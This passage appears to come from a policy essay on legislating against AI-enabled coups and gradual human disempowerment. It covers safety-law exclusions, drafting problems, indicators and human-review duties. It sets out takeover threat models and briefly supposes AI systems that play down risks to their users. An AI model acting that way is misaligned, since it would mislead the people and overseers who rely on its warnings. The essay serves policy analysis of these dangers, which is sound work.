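The exclusion would not cover an unlawful coup, but a developer may be unable to recognise one in time. Suppose a President ordered an AI system to monitor every government employee's messages for signs of disloyalty, citing a secret legal opinion that allowed it. Courts might rule the order unlawful two years later. Until then, the developer could reasonably treat the risk as excluded and leave it out of its safety framework. The law would therefore require less of developers when their customer is the government,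 even though the government has the most power to abuse their products.

A narrower exclusion might cover only activity that Congress had specifically authorised and an inspector general could examine. It would still protect ordinary defence contracts. The exclusion in the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) applies only to the federal government, so use by a state police force or a foreign ruler is still covered if it meets the rest of the definition.

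European law comes closer, since the systemic risks it covers can include harm to society and concentration of power. But the AI Act does not apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the systems people attempting a coup would most need.

### Drafting a direct prohibition

A legislature might try to forbid the outcome in one sentence: "No developer shall materially contribute to the loss of human control over major institutions." In a hypothetical test of this rule, a national benefits office buys AI systems from five developers. In 2030 the systems draft decisions, and officials spend 20 minutes checking each one. By 2035 they spend one minute. By 2040 officials see only appeals, and an AI system writes the summaries they read.

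**Actor.** The sentence binds the developers, but the benefits office chose to buy the systems, ministers cut the staff, and voters may have approved the savings. A developer cannot tell a ministry how long its officials should spend on a file. A law that bound everyone who contributed would cover most of the country.

**Act.** Each developer sold software that worked. A sales manager in 2030 could not tell from the sentence which contract to refuse, since the same product might help officials catch their own mistakes. A drafter could forbid sales to agencies that intend to remove human review, but few agencies would state such a plan, and the agency in this example never had one.

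**Causation.** The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant. By that test, none of the five developers caused the loss, because if any one had withdrawn, the other four would have taken over its work within months. All five, including the smallest, meet the "materially contribute" standard.

Courts have dealt before with harms that any of several parties may have caused. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let women with cancer sue the makers of DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, and divided the damages by market share because nobody could tell which company had made the pills each mother took. But doctors could trace those women's injuries to a known drug. In the benefits office, nobody could say how much of the lost control came from software and how much from budget cuts.

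**Measurement.** *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores human agency from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). According to the paper, any score requires a value judgement about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. If one expert gave the benefits office 0.8 in 2040 because a minister could still cancel the contracts, and another gave it 0.2 because no remaining staff knew how to decide a claim, a judge would have no legal reason to prefer either score.

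**Timing.** Suppose the experts agreed on a score of 0.9 in 2030 and it then fell by 0.03 a year. It would drop below 0.5 in the fourteenth year, but it would fall by the same amount that year as in every other. If the offence required a permanent loss, a prosecutor would also have to prove that nobody could restore control, and a successful prosecution would be evidence that somebody could.

Changing "loss" to "unreasonable risk of loss" would let a court act earlier, and replacing "major institutions" with a list would make clear where the rule applied. Neither change solves the problem of causation or specifies what a developer must do. A more workable sentence would regulate the benefits office: "No agency shall refuse a benefit unless a named official has read the file and can decide otherwise." This sentence identifies an actor, an act and a record that a court can inspect, but it covers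 only a tiny part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

### Three numbers that might stand in

Economic and administrative statistics might show the drift before anyone could prove a loss.

| Indicator | What it would catch wrongly | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | Profits that companies move into a country for tax reasons | Pay concentrated among a few AI executives |
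| Share of state revenue from wages | A deliberate switch to taxes on spending or land | A dictatorship that taxes wages heavily |
| Government decisions without human review | Harmless automation, such as issuing parking permits | Officials who approve whatever the system recommends |

Labour's share has the longest record, but it changes for many reasons. Ireland's GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved assets there. If a country's workers earn 60 out of a national income of 100 and foreign companies add 25 in profits, labour's share drops from 60 to 48 per cent although no worker earns less. The share can also fall while workers prosper. If wages rise from 60 to 90 while national income rises from 100 to 300, workers earn 50 per cent more but their share halves to 30 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues would, by their argument, consider that a real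 warning of relative disempowerment, though many voters would call it a success.

The share of revenue from wages is closer to the rentier-state argument. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that employers who replace workers with AI pay less payroll tax, so this share should fall with automation. It would fall further if a government made up the loss by taxing companies' use of AI, as the paper suggests.

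The link between revenue and democracy is also weaker than those who cite it imply. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the tokens that AI systems process, lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states where most citizens live in abject poverty despite the oil. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich, though neither is a democracy. Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, has remained a democracy despite large oil revenues. Its example supports the paper's broader advice to legislate before governments come to depend on AI revenue.

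Counting decisions made without human review is the most direct of the three, but a simple count treats every decision alike. Suppose an agency makes 10 million address changes automatically each year and its officials decide 1,000 detention cases. About 99.99 per cent of its decisions already have no human review. Automating every detention case as well would raise that figure by only 0.01 percentage points. Separate figures for decisions about liberty, income and the use of force would help reveal such a change.

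A count would also include rubber-stamped approvals as reviews. An official who approves 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. A better test would copy airport security, where screening machines sometimes insert an image of a weapon into the scan of an ordinary bag to see whether the operator notices. An inspector could likewise plant 200 wrong recommendations among a benefits office's files. If officials corrected 180 of them, the review would be doing some good, but if they corrected only 15, it would be largely for show. The test wouldn't show who sets the policy, but it would show whether officials catch errors, and a court could understand the result.

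Kulveit and colleagues suggest other measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation. Most would need new reporting duties, and companies could influence the figures by having a person sign off on the system's decisions.

### Duties that a legislature could write now

**Process.** European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so a company cannot always escape the rule by having a person sign off at the end. A statute could go further and require the planted-error test for decisions about liberty or income. Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to serve mostly as stopgaps, because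 companies and states will try harder to avoid human oversight as the value lost to it grows.

Limits on government use of AI would address the coup problem more directly than duties on developers. Since 1878 the Posse Comitatus Act has limited when the American government can use the army to enforce domestic law. A modern equivalent could require that several officials from different branches authorise any domestic use of automated force, that the government keep logs courts can read, and that outsiders test military systems for hidden loyalties. Such a law would restore some of the check that soldiers provide when they refuse an order. A government planning to seize power might ignore it, but officials and soldiers could at least cite a clear rule when they objected.

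**Competition and constitutional law.** Antitrust law could stop one company from controlling the AI systems that everyone else depends on, which would make a coup by its executives less likely. It would do little about gradual disempowerment, where each of a thousand firms might replace its staff because its competitors had. Strong competition could speed this up. Constitutions already reserve many offices for people, but that rule doesn't stop a president from signing whatever an AI system drafts.

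*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the remedy for many kinds of disempowerment will be political, since people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. That is true at first, but it is less reassuring if the state has stopped depending on its voters, the stage that most concerns Kulveit and colleagues.

**Sunset and review clauses.** A law could let an agency automate a function for five years, after which the permission would lapse unless the legislature renewed it. Legislatures often renew such permissions with little thought. Congress extended some of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers several times before letting them lapse in 2020. An agency that had dismissed its experts might also be unable to return to manual work, leaving the legislature little choice but to renew. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* summarises work by Subramanyam Sahoo in which delegation reduces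 human ability until resistance becomes almost impossible. The law could therefore require the agency to run the function without AI for, say, one week a year and tell the legislature how it went.

**Indicators that force a decision.** A statute could require the legislature to vote when an indicator crossed a set threshold. None of the indicators above is reliable enough to prove an offence, but they would only need to be reliable enough to start a debate, much as Germany's court used an uncertain carbon budget to require planning. The most important choice is what happens until the legislature votes. If further automation of detention decisions stopped, agencies and their suppliers would press for a vote, whereas without any such consequence the legislature could hold a hearing and do nothing more. But a legislature can usually undo its own triggers. An American law of 2010 orders automatic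 spending cuts when new laws add to the deficit, and Congress has repeatedly cancelled or postponed them.

### Acting early or waiting

Davidson would leave much of this until later. He argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it, and they could use more capable AI to help solve it, whereas a sudden takeover or coup could leave no time to respond. A legislature that acted now would be using often misleading indicators to regulate an outcome nobody has seen, and it might block medical or administrative improvements. It would also have less time for dangers with better evidence.

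*Position* takes the opposite view of timing, because the governments that would have to pass the law may lose their reason to do so. David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what needs changing, and by the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. When Davidson himself tried to construct the most convincing version of the argument, he imagined people choosing AI systems that played down the risks and treating warnings as attacks on their status, in which case more time would not bring more understanding.

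The choice is easier for measures that would be worth having even if the theory were wrong. In the Netherlands, the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring algorithm, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Working human review, readable logs and staff who can still do the job would have been useful there, and a legislature can justify all three without predicting the end of human influence. A cap on labour's replacement by AI, or a permanent ban on automating whole areas of government, would cost far more and depends much more heavily on the theory. If a legislature had already required someone to collect better evidence, it could reasonably wait for that evidence before adopting either.
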